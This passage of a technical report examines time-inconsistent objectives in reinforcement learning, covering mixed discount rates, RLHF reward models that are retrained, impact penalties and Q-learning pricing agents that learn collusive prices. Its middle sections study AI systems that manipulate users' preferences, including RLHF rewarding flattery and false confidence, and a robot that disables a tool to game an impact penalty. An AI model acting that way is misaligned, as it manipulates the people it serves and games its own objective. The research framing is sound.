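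A bonus for randomness can prevent this by making the action probabilities change more smoothly. Huang, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove in *Policy Iteration Achieves Regularized Equilibrium under Time Inconsistency* that policy iteration with such a bonus converges exponentially fast to an equilibrium for a class of continuous-time problems, even though individual rounds may not improve the policy. Cao and Wang prove a similar result for discrete-time problems when discounting is strong. They also give a two-state example with weak discounting in which the method settles into alternating between two policies, although only one equilibrium exists.

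The bonus also changes the problem, so the equilibrium the method finds may differ from the original one. Cao and Wang limit this error in their setting, but Guo, Huang and Yu (2026), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, warn that it could be considerable in some financial problems. Their own algorithm doesn't use the bonus and learns from experience, whereas Huang and colleagues' method requires a known model of the environment. In two investment problems, the learned policies closely matched solutions that Guo and colleagues calculated separately. In one of these problems, results varied noticeably more between training runs with non-exponential discounting than with exponential discounting.

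The earlier check on whether training increases the stated objective does not work for these algorithms, because no single return has to rise as training approaches an equilibrium. The test for the finished policy is instead whether any one self could do better by changing its own action while all the later selves keep to theirs.

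## Handling objectives that combine several discount rates or change over time

A constant discount factor keeps one agent's plans consistent over time. But many systems serve several people, or one person with several goals, and each person or goal may have a different discount rate. Averaging their preferences can make the plans inconsistent.

Suppose a household robot gives equal weight to two people, one with γ = 0.9 and one with γ = 0.5. It can collect a reward of 10 at some step or 13.5 one step later.

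| | 10 now | 13.5 at step 1 | 10 at step 10 | 13.5 at step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 10 | 12.15 | 3.49 | 4.24 |
| γ = 0.5 | 10 | 6.75 | 0.010 | 0.007 |
| Average | 10 | 9.45 | 1.75 | 2.12 |

Both people are consistent, since the patient one always prefers to wait and the impatient one always prefers the 10. The average of their valuations is higher for the 10 when it is available immediately, but higher for waiting when both rewards are ten steps away. At that distance the impatient person hardly values either reward, so the patient person's preference determines which option has the higher average.

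Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this happens with any fixed weights, as long as the members value each reward equally and at least two members with different discount factors have nonzero weight. The group's discount factor from one step to the next starts at the weighted average, here 0.7, and rises towards the most patient member's 0.9. If the members' discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group discounts hyperbolically. An economist who fits a single-agent model to a population's average behaviour can therefore find a bias towards the present that nobody in the population has.

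### Letting the weights shift

Pitis applies the problem to procrastination in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*. At each step, an agent either plays, earning a reward of 0.5 discounted at γ = 0.5, or works, earning 0.3 discounted at γ = 0.9. The agent adds the two discounted returns.

| Plan | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
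| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays once, planning to work from then on. At the next step it faces the same four plans with the same values, so it plays again. It never starts working, so it ends up following the worst of the four plans.

Pitis proves that no fixed weights can prevent this. He assumes the four axioms about chance, and that the combined preference is indifferent between two options whenever every separate objective is. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, the combined value must then be a weighted sum, w₁V₁ + w₂V₂, apart from a constant. The rest of the argument is short:

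1. Before a step, the future after that step contributes w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂ to the combined value.
2. After the step, the same future is worth w₁V₁ + w₂V₂.
3. For the two to rank all futures alike, the first must be a positive multiple of the second. Call the multiple γ.
4. So w₁γ₁ = γw₁ and w₂γ₂ = γw₂, which is possible only if γ₁ = γ₂.

Updating the weights after each step makes the agent consistent again. Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor, so weights of 1 and 1 become 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. At the second step, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 3) = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

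This commits the agent to the sum of the two returns as it stood at step 0. However, the reward then depends on history, because playing counts for less at the second step than at the first, even though nothing else has changed. The state must include one extra number per objective to track the weights, which is much less than the whole history.

The objective with the highest discount factor soon outweighs the others. After ten steps, work has 357 times the weight of play. In the household with the same two discount factors, the impatient person's share of the total weight falls from a half to 0.3 per cent over the same ten steps. That person had little reason to object at step 0, when step 10 hardly mattered to them, but may well object when step 10 arrives.

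Pitis also worries that full consistency lets an agent's preferences at the first step determine everything it does afterwards. As a compromise, he proposes "historical discounting", which moves the weights part of the way back towards their starting values after each step. He tests it on an agent whose tastes change over the first ten steps, until it values play only once every ten steps. With full commitment, the agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.20 by its first preferences. With no commitment, it plays for five steps and then once every ten, which is worth 2.64 by the same measure. If the weights keep 90 per cent of their shifted value at each step, it plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays once every ten, which is worth 3.11. This is about 3 per cent less than under full commitment, but the agent gets the occasional play it later wants. However, it is no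 longer perfectly consistent.

### Ways out of the social-choice result

A planner could combine preferences without using a weighted sum, for example by looking after whichever member is worst off. Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers such alternatives too. It concerns smooth rules that rank streams of shared consumption and respect unanimity, so that if everyone prefers one stream, the group does too. If members' discount factors can differ, a time-consistent rule of this kind must copy one member's preferences. Voting doesn't solve the problem, because unless the available streams are severely restricted, it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

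But "time-consistent" covers more here than keeping to a plan. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, separate time consistency in that narrower sense from two other properties:

- Time invariance: the group ranks futures by the same rule at every date.
- Stationarity: at any one date, putting the same step before two futures does not change their ranking.

Any two of stationarity, consistency and invariance imply the third. If a group takes into account members with different discount factors, its preferences can't be stationary, so it has to give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv implicitly keep invariance, and so give up consistency. Millner and Heal give up invariance and arrive at the same shifting weights as Pitis: each member's starting weight is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is that member's discount factor, and the results are rescaled to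 sum to 1.

The other options are to let one member decide, impose a common discount factor, overrule unanimous preferences or accept reversals. Shifting the weights over time seems the least objectionable option when there is a natural date to count from. In Millner and Heal's example, 60-year-old twins inherit a fortune and a planner gives each an equal share. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent far more of hers than patient Bertha. If the planner applied equal weights again, it would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. A planner whose weights had shifted since the inheritance would leave the savings alone, which most people would probably find fairer.

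A starting date is harder to defend when successive generations of a country decide how much oil to extract, because the later generations weren't there at the start. Millner and Heal predict, without endorsing it, that each generation will apply its own weights afresh.

The distinction also affects how to interpret Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, in which people chose payments for others whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of the choosers favoured the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent by the experimenters' definition. Millner and Heal point out that people made each choice only once, between fixed payment schedules. The results are strong evidence against stationarity, but testing time consistency would require asking the same person again after the first payment had been made.

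### When an agent can change the preferences it serves

The agent's actions can also change a person's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. Besides the ordinary state, the model includes the person's "cognitive state", meaning whatever affects their judgement, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the agent's actions can change both the ordinary state and the cognitive state.

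In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob's original preferences give a reward of −100 for being shown them. The first exposure turns him into a believer, and his new preferences give +100 for each further exposure. If doing nothing scores 0 and each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, three exposures total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the system does better by changing him. If the exposures continue forever and rewards are discounted by γ per step, the total is −100 + 100γ/(1−γ), which is positive whenever γ is above 0.5.

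This agent's preferences are consistent. Once the state includes Bob's cognitive state, the reward is Markov, and the plan to change him stays optimal at every step. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, since exposing him yields no net gain within two steps. But it can encourage other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks immediately but later makes users trust the recommendations less, so only a system with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it.

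### Whose preferences should count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that judge each step | Influence it rewards or rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Rewards winning people over, whatever they wanted before |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
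| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at that step without the system | Gives no credit for improving on the natural course, and can still reward harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those the person has at that step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Rules out all influence, even good influence |
| Myopic reward | Those the person has now, counting only the current step | Rewards influence that pays at once, such as clickbait |
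| Privileged reward | One set that the designer picks as correct | Rewards whatever influence serves that set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Allows only policies that each set ranks at least as high as inaction |

Final reward is worse for Bob than real-time reward. A single exposure is enough to make influencing him worthwhile, because his judgement as a believer replaces the original −100 with +100. Carroll and colleagues think final reward resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. Such training can reward flattery or false confidence if it wins the reader over.

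An assistant that maximises initial reward leaves Bob alone if he starts with his original preferences, but keeps him a believer if he starts as one. This objective can also favour changing a person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. To maximise his initial reward, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he then scores each step at −10.

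ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. Besides the condition in the table, it requires that no other policy meeting that condition be better for one set of preferences and at least as good for the rest. In Bob's case, doing nothing is the only policy that meets both requirements.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective can be definitive, because each of the eight either rewards undesirable influence in some example or is too cautious to be useful. Those failures don't rule out a better objective, but they also make a more general argument. If the system instead offered Bob exercise classes, which he dislikes at first and later values, many people would approve of the influence, even with the same numbers. A formula that uses only the numbers can't be right about both cases, so someone has to judge which changes are acceptable.

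Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reply that designers should set standards for how preferences change, because people form their preferences partly through the tools they use and no design is neutral. They want the changes to be coherent, well informed, free of manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. These standards fill a gap that Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, since their reward functions can't directly score a move from one set of preferences to another. But someone still has to make the difficult judgement of what counts as manipulation.

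Five of the eight objectives (real-time, final, initial, natural shifts and privileged reward) give each course of events a single score, so an agent can maximise any of them as a fixed utility. Of the other three, the constrained version also limits which policies are allowed, the myopic version sets a new objective at each step, and ParetoUD is a test that several policies may pass. An agent can therefore maximise a fixed utility even when preferences change, but choosing that utility means deciding whose preferences count.

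### Penalties that depend on the agent's own options

Rewards meant to prevent side effects can also cause inconsistency. An impact penalty subtracts reward when the agent changes the world relative to a baseline, such as what would have happened if it had done nothing. Some designs update the baseline at each step and compare each action with doing nothing from the previous step.

*Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* finds that the moving baseline is not the cause of the inconsistency. Suppose a robot loses a point for each vase it breaks in a step that would have stayed intact if it had stood still for that step. That penalty depends only on the previous state and the current one, so it is an ordinary reward, and the robot has no reason to restrict its later choices.

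Problems arise when the penalty measures what the agent *could* do. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 5 for fetching a parcel from a storeroom that also contains a vault. The penalty is any increase, compared with standing still, in the value of the best thing the robot could do next. Opening the vault would be worth 8 by this measure, so entering the storeroom incurs a penalty of 8 and fetching the parcel yields 5 − 8 = −3. But if the robot first disables the tool that opens the vault, which reduces its reward by 1, entering adds no new power and the total is 5 − 1 = 4. The robot therefore gives up reward to remove an option it never intended to use, whereas an agent with an ordinary reward gains nothing by taking options away from its later self.

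This conclusion depends on how we describe the problem. We could keep the robot's list of actions unchanged and treat the broken tool as part of the state, so that "open the vault" does nothing in that state. The robot would then count as time-consistent, because it is moving to a better state, even though its behaviour is the same. A reader's comment on the post suggests having something outside the robot calculate the penalty as if the robot still had all its options. Disabling the tool would then yield 5 − 8 − 1 = −4, so the robot would not disable it.

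### Reward models retrained during training

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which they will prefer. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the reward model learned from. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), training may then miss the best policy even with unlimited data. One remedy is to collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model and updating the policy, so the policy trains on a series of different reward functions.

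When a reward model is retrained repeatedly, the successive rewards may all be estimates of one objective. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this by using a large fixed reward model in place of human judges and retraining much smaller reward models over four rounds. The small models came closer to matching the large one, and the policies scored higher on it, although the gains levelled off after three rounds. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was most reliable, because policies that had learned to exploit an early reward model rarely recovered.

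The whole process in that experiment has one objective, the fixed standard, even though no round optimises it directly. Real judges' standards may change, however. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that people's moral preferences can shift over time, so a model trained on their preferences at one point may fail to predict later decisions.

We can also define one objective for the whole loop by scoring each policy with the reward model that its own answers would produce. For example, suppose people value an answer of x pages at x(2−x), so one page is worth 1 and two pages are worth nothing. The reward model gives every page the same value, φ. If we retrain it only on answers of the current length, x, φ becomes 2−x. The policy's score is then φx = x(2−x), which has a slope of 2−2x and is highest at one page.

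Standard training treats φ as fixed while it updates the policy, so it uses a slope of 2−x. Starting from short answers and taking small steps, it lengthens them until they reach two pages, which people consider worthless. The slope is missing the term −x, which is the effect of longer answers on the next reward model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives this "parameter-steering" term in general and shows that standard methods omit it. Without the term, the update doesn't follow the objective's gradient, just as policy-gradient updates don't when they omit the factor γ^t. The paper's method restores an approximation of the term, and it prevented the failure in small simulations and with a language model of about a billion parameters.

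Restoring the term helps here because people's values stay fixed and each retraining corrects the reward model. But the term also gives a bonus to answers that push the reward model towards overrating them, as Gauthier and colleagues note. If the answers could also change the judges, following the full gradient would reward that change, as it did with Bob.

Retraining can also settle on a policy that is not the best once we account for how the environment or reward responds to it. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of solution in this setting. A performatively optimal policy scores highest when we judge each policy in the environment it creates. A performatively stable policy only has to score highest in the environment it has already created. In the example, one page is optimal but not stable, because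 longer answers score higher if φ stays at 1. Two pages are stable because φ is then 0 and no other length scores higher. Chen and Huang report that earlier algorithms all aimed at stable policies. Their algorithm reaches an optimal policy if a bonus for randomness is strong enough relative to the environment's response.

Sometimes the process has no stable point. Suppose answers must be between half a page and three pages long, and each round trains the policy fully before retraining the reward model. At half a page, φ is 1.5, so the policy switches to three pages. At three pages, φ is −1, so it switches back, and the cycle repeats forever. Each round has a clear objective, but the process as a whole has only a sequence of objectives. If the reward model learned from all earlier rounds, as in Wolf and colleagues' best version, the policy would stay at half a page for more than twenty rounds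 before trying three pages again.

Frequent changes to an objective can destabilise training even when each is small. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies teams of agents that receive extra rewards for reaching promising states. If the scores for those states stay fixed, the extra rewards cancel out over a run, apart from an amount that no policy can affect, so the best policies stay the same. When the weights behind the scores changed after every episode, training became unstable, although the extra rewards were only about 5 per cent as large as the ordinary ones. Methods that reuse old data made this worse, because an experience stored at episode 1,000 kept its original reward when training reused it thousands of episodes later.

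## Measuring how the discount factor changes what pricing algorithms learn

Developers shift the objective themselves when they retrain a reward model. In a market where several programs are learning, what an action earns depends on what the others have learned so far. In the earlier example of two shops, high prices held only if γ was at least 0.5, but that calculation assumed the shops already knew the profits and each other's strategies. Economists have tested what happens when pricing programs know neither and learn by trial and error.

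### Two sellers that learn from their own profits

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two sellers that set prices with Q-learning. Each product costs 1 to make. The share of customers who buy from seller 1 is:

share = e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither seller. If the sellers met only once, both would charge 1.47 in equilibrium. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92. The programs choose among 15 equally spaced prices, from slightly below 1.47 to slightly above 1.92.

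Each program remembers only the two prices from the previous period. That gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and, with 15 possible prices in each, 3,375 estimates. After each period the program applies the Q-learning update to the price it charged:

new estimate = (1−α) × old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the new state)

In the main experiment, γ is 0.95 and the learning rate α is 0.15. If the old estimate is 6, the profit is 0.32, and the best estimate in the new state is 6.2, then the term in brackets is 6.21 and the estimate rises to about 6.03.

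The programs start with estimates that would be correct against a rival that sets prices at random. In period t, each program picks a random price with probability e^(−βt), and otherwise picks the price with the highest estimate. When β is 0.000004, the chance of a random price is 67 per cent after 100,000 periods and about 2 per cent after a million. A session ends when the price with the highest estimate has not changed for either program in any state for 100,000 consecutive periods, or after a billion periods.

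A single Q-learning program can find the best policy under certain conditions, one of which is that an action in a given state always has the same chances of leading to each reward and next state. A rival that is also learning breaks this condition. If both sellers charged 1.78 last period, seller 1's profit from charging 1.78 again depends on whether seller 2 repeats its price, undercuts or experiments, and seller 2's behaviour changes as it learns. The problem is therefore non-stationary, and seller 1's estimates partly reflect policies that seller 2 has since abandoned. There is no general proof that two such programs will settle on stable strategies, or that those strategies will be best responses to each other, so Calvano and colleagues checked both after training.

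Nearly all of the sessions settled. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion with an index based on profits, which they call the profit gain. It averaged 85 per cent over 1,000 sessions and stayed between 70 and 90 per cent when they varied α and β. The index rises faster than prices do. If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.323, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. The profit gain is then 87 per cent, although the price is 68 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

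To check for best responses, they froze both sellers' policies and calculated the true value of every price in every state against the rival's policy. In about half of the sessions, both sellers were playing a best response in the states that normal play reaches (the on-path states), which makes the pair a Nash equilibrium. Sellers in the other sessions came close to a best response, and the average loss from not playing one was 0.2 per cent of profit over all sessions. Subgame-perfect play, which requires a best response in off-path states too, was very rare. Sessions that reached a Nash equilibrium had almost the same profit gain as the rest, so the high prices didn't depend on sellers overlooking much more profitable prices in on-path states.

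The programs learned policies that were specific to the rivals they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. The programs regained most of that loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

### Forcing one seller to cut its price

High prices alone don't explain why neither seller undercuts the other. If both charge 1.78, one seller can raise its profit from 0.323 to 0.355 for one period by cutting its price to 1.62. Calvano and colleagues tested whether the rival's reaction makes such a cut unprofitable overall. They froze the learned policies, forced one seller to make the most profitable one-period cut, and then let both policies set prices again.

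The rival cut its own price in the next period, and both sellers then raised their prices gradually. In most cases prices returned to their earlier level within five to seven periods. The first cut was unprofitable in more than 95 per cent of cases, and on average it reduced that seller's discounted profits by 3 to 4 per cent.

When one seller was forced to cut its price from 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54, whether the cut was large or small. After a small cut to 1.74, the first seller also lowered its price further, to about 1.55. Calvano and colleagues interpret this pattern as punishment, arguing that a system simply drifting back to its resting point would not first move further away. Later tests cast doubt on this interpretation.

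The programs never learned the rule "charge low forever after any cut". While both are still experimenting, one will soon charge a low price by accident, and under this rule both would then charge low prices forever. Policies that return to high prices persist despite such accidents.

### What happens at lower discount factors

If the sellers followed that permanent-punishment rule, the monopoly price would hold only if γ were about 0.4 or more, by the same calculation as for the two shops.

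The learned profit gain falls as γ falls, from over 80 per cent to 16 per cent at γ = 0.35, and the decline begins well above γ = 0.4. At 16 per cent the sellers are pricing almost competitively, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available one would give about 12 per cent. As γ falls below 0.35, the profit gain rises slightly, even though a seller that cares less about the future should have less reason to keep its price high.

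Calvano and colleagues think this is because γ also changes how fast the programs learn. If a program stays in one state and keeps choosing the same price, its estimate appears on both sides of the update, and each update removes a share α(1−γ) of the remaining error.

| γ | Share of the error removed, α = 0.15 | Updates needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0075 | 92 |
| 0.35 | 0.0975 | 7 |
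| 0 | 0.15 | 4 |

At a low γ, the latest profits quickly overwrite what the program learned before. This can harm learning while the rival is still experimenting often, because many of those profits result from the rival's random prices. The profit gain also falls when γ gets very close to 1, where Q-learning is known to work badly.

This makes it risky to read γ as the seller's patience. Lowering it produces a program that gives less weight to future profit and also learns faster, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A cleaner test would lower α along with γ, for example to about 0.012 at γ = 0.35, which would keep α(1−γ) at 0.0075. Patience probably still explains part of the large fall, because the fall is in the direction theory predicts. Programs without memory, which cannot respond to a price cut, also earned only slightly more than rounding would give them.

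### When sellers can see demand change

In 1986 the economists Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner argued that colluding sellers are most tempted to undercut each other in a boom, when there are more sales to capture. To keep colluding, impatient sellers may therefore have to charge less in booms than in slumps.

Ye (2025) tested this with Q-learning in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*. Customers buy 6 − p units in a slump and 10 − p in a boom, where p is the lower of two sellers' prices. Slumps and booms are equally likely each period, and both sellers see which it is before setting their prices. Production costs nothing. The seller with the lower price makes all the sales, and the sellers split them if their prices are equal.

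The monopoly price is 3 in a slump and 5 in a boom. At those prices, each seller's half of the profit is 4.5 in a slump and 12.5 in a boom, or 8.5 on average. A seller that slightly undercuts the other in a boom gains the other's 12.5, but permanent punishment then loses it future profit worth 8.5γ/(1−γ). The sellers can therefore sustain the monopoly price in booms only if γ is at least 0.595. They can sustain a boom price of 3 if γ is at least 0.583, and below that the boom price has to be lower than the slump price. If γ is below 0.5, they can sustain only competitive prices.

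| γ | Most common pattern | Average slump price | Average boom price | Share of monopoly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | Higher prices in booms (79% of sessions) | 2.14 | 3.13 | 72% |
| 0.66 | Lower prices in booms (60% of sessions) | 1.44 | 0.77 | 33% |

The programs learned both patterns and priced competitively near γ = 0.5. These outcomes appeared in the order the theory predicts as γ changed, but at different thresholds. At γ = 0.66 the full monopoly price is still sustainable in booms under the theory, yet most sessions had lower prices in booms. Higher boom prices became the majority pattern only above γ = 0.90. The theory describes the most profitable equilibrium available, which the programs may not find by trial and error. The result at γ = 0.66 also depended on the learning settings α and β. With other values, most sessions settled on the same low price in both conditions.

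Ye also removed past prices from the programs' memory. At γ = 0.66, nearly every session then became competitive, so the pattern there depended on remembering prices. At γ = 0.96, 79 per cent of sessions had higher prices in booms, exactly as before. Sellers that don't remember prices cannot punish a cut, so the threat of punishment can't explain this pattern, even though the theory predicts it for patient sellers. With full memory, the best available price cut was unprofitable only about half of the time. Ye considers this enough to support high prices, but it is much weaker evidence of punishment than Calvano and colleagues found.

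### High prices without foresight or memory

Pricing algorithms can learn to charge high prices even when they have no memory and place no weight on future profits. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023), in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, simulated two such sellers of identical goods. Each unit costs 2 to produce, the cheaper seller gets all the customers, and no customer pays more than 10. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, depending on which of two equilibria the sellers reach. Over 100 runs, the median learned price was 8.34 and the lowest was 5.06.

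This happens because each program updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged. All estimates start between 10 and 20, higher than any possible profit, so the programs try many prices and lower each estimate when the profit falls short of it. A price that a rival undercuts earns nothing, and its estimate keeps falling while the program continues to charge it. Eventually both sellers may charge 8.34 at the same time. Each then earns half of 6.34, or 3.17, and keeps charging 8.34 if its estimates for all other prices are lower. Charging 8.24 would earn about 6.2, but the program's estimate for 8.24 may be too low, because it dates from periods when the rival was charging less. The program never charges 8.24 again, so it never corrects that estimate.

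Asker and colleagues also tested programs that calculate what every price would have earned against the rival's actual price, then update all their estimates. In all 100 runs, these programs reached a price of 2.13 after about 105 periods. Both versions had a γ of 0, so the update rule caused the whole difference. Random experiments had a limited effect on the high prices. Telling the programs that customers buy less at higher prices lowered them much more, because it let the programs revise their estimates for some prices they hadn't charged.

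Programs that updated every estimate charged more than the competitive price once they gave weight to the future and remembered past prices, but still much less than programs that updated only one estimate. Part of this increase came from the threat of being punished with lower profits after a price cut. But Asker and colleagues compared these programs with memoryless ones and found that a significant part of the gap from competitive prices was not due to punishment.

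Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a different mechanism, in which memoryless programs keep experimenting forever. Two players each have $2 and can keep it or invest it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, and the players split it equally. With g = 1.8, each gets $3.60 if both invest and $2 if both keep their money. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money is always the better choice in a single round.

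The Q-learning programs nevertheless invest most of the time, in a repeating cycle:

1. While both invest, each program's estimate for investing reflects the 3.6 it earns.
2. An occasional experiment with keeping the money earns 3.8, so the estimate for keeping rises until one program switches.
3. The other program soon switches too, and both now earn 2. They update the estimate for keeping almost every round, so it falls quickly.
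4. They rarely try investing during this phase, so that estimate still reflects the time when both invested. It is soon the higher of the two, and both programs go back to investing.

Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling because the programs experiment independently but their errors keep their choices synchronised. They prove that, in a continuous-time approximation where both programs start with the same estimates, the cycle can occur only if the probability of experimenting is below 1 − √((2−g)/g). This limit is 0.67 at g = 1.8 and 0.18 at g = 1.2.

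The discount factor, γ, does not appear in this limit and cancels out of the formula for the share of time spent investing. Without memory there is only one state, so γ adds the same future value to the update whichever action the program takes. In this model, a γ of 0.9 and a γ of 0 lead to the same amount of cooperation. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that the theory matches simulations less well when the settings differ from the original ones, partly because the approximation assumes a vanishingly small learning rate.

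These results seem to conflict with the nearly competitive prices that Calvano and colleagues found for programs without memory. *Learned Collusion* (2023) points to a difference in experimentation, which fades in the Calvano study but continues forever in Banchio and Mantegazza's. That may not be the whole explanation, because Ye cites more recent simulations by Lambin in which programs without memory reached high prices in the same kind of market.

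The cycle also depends on timing. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let each seller change its price at random moments. When the two sellers never changed prices at the same moment, memoryless programs earned roughly competitive profits. When one seller returned to a high price, its rival was still charging a low one, so the attempt to raise prices failed. Programs with memory kept their high profits if they could observe the rival's current price, but lost most of those profits if they could observe only its average price since their own last change. All these programs used a γ of 0.95.

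### Training pricing agents without a discount factor

In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the economist Kevin Frick removed the discount factor and trained sellers to maximise average profit per period. One reason is that pricing periods are short. With half-hour periods, even a γ of 0.99 reduces the weight of profits a year away to about 10⁻⁷⁷. Raising γ close enough to 1 to avoid this brings back the problem of very large value estimates. Frick also accepts Naik and colleagues' objection to discounting.

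The sellers compete in Calvano and colleagues' market, but they use neural networks and can charge any price within the range. They trained for about 50,000 periods instead of roughly a million, which is still almost six years if a period lasts an hour. Over 100 runs, the profit gain averaged about 30 per cent, ranging from 10 to 60. Two sellers pricing at random would get about 40 per cent, so the average alone is poor evidence of collusion.

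Frick repeated the forced-price-cut test on the frozen policies, and the cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of cases. In those cases, the rival cut its price for one period, and both sellers then gradually returned to higher prices. This figure is hard to interpret, because it was 41 per cent after only 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to the competitive level. Most of the profitable cuts gained very little, typically hundredths of a per cent. Frick mentions that another algorithm, PPO, reached a profit gain above 80 per cent in around 5,000 periods, but by charging high prices whatever its rival did.

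So pricing agents can learn to respond to price cuts without a discount factor in their training. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing the discount factor, because it also changed the algorithm and the available prices.

Even when training uses no discount factor, whether a price cut counts as profitable depends on how the tester weights later profits. Suppose a cut raises profit by 20 per cent for one period and the rival never responds. The gain is 0.2 per cent when averaged over 100 periods, but about 1 per cent when discounted at γ = 0.95. If the rival does respond, the cut can be unprofitable at a high γ and profitable at a low one against the same frozen policy. At γ = 0, later punishment has no weight, so no policy can deter the cut.

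## Testing learned pricing strategies against every possible deviation

Forcing a seller to cut its price for one period tests its learned strategy against only one alternative, in which it cuts once and then returns to the learned strategy. A seller that maximises discounted profit must do at least as well as it would under every alternative, including plans that keep cutting while the rival retaliates. The market that Calvano and colleagues simulated, with 15 prices and 225 states, allows more than 10²⁶⁴ strategies without randomness, but it isn't necessary to try them one at a time.

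Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, audited trained sellers in this market. Their main tests amount to the following procedure:

1. Switch off learning and experimentation, so that each policy is a fixed table with one price for every pair of previous prices.
2. Hold one seller's policy fixed and calculate the other seller's best response to it exactly.
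3. Force price rises as well as price cuts, and compare the rival's reactions.
4. Pair each policy with a partner from a different training run.
5. Repeat the forced changes on randomly generated policies, to see which patterns appear without any training.

Freezing the partner's strategy makes the exact calculation possible because the next state then depends only on the current state and the seller's own price. Dynamic programming starts with a guess at the value of each state. It then repeatedly replaces each guess with the highest sum of current profit and γ times the next state's value that the seller can get from any price, until the values stop changing.

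### A cut that fails and a plan that succeeds

The two shops from the start of the report show why the exact calculation matters. Each earns 3 if both charge the high price and 1 if both charge the low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose γ is 0.9 and shop 1 has learned to charge high in every state. Shop 2 charges low for one period after shop 1 undercuts it, and otherwise charges high. (If both charged low in the last period, neither undercut the other, so shop 2 goes back to the high price.)

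| What shop 1 does | Its profits | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Always charges high | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | 30 |
| Charges low once, then high | 5, 0, 3, 3, … | 29.3 |
| Always charges low | 5, 1, 5, 1, … | 31.05 |

When shop 1 is forced to cut its price, shop 2 retaliates, both prices then return to the high level, and shop 1 loses 0.7. The retaliation punishes a single cut, but it lasts only one period, so shop 1 can earn 3.5 per cent more than it does now by undercutting shop 2 every other period.

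Dynamic programming finds this plan with two values, F when shop 2 is about to charge high and P when it is about to charge low. If shop 2 is about to charge low, shop 1 does best to charge low too, so P = 1 + 0.9F. If shop 2 is about to charge high, shop 1 can get 3 + 0.9F by charging high or 5 + 0.9P by charging low. The solution is F = 31.05 and P = 28.95, and charging low is best in both cases.

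After a price cut, which never happens in normal play, Shop 1's learned policy mistakenly charges the high price and earns nothing, when the low price would earn 1. If changing a single action can't improve a policy in any state, changing a series of actions can't improve it either. Forcing a cut from the usual prices checks only the states that normal play reaches, so it can miss a mistake like this one.

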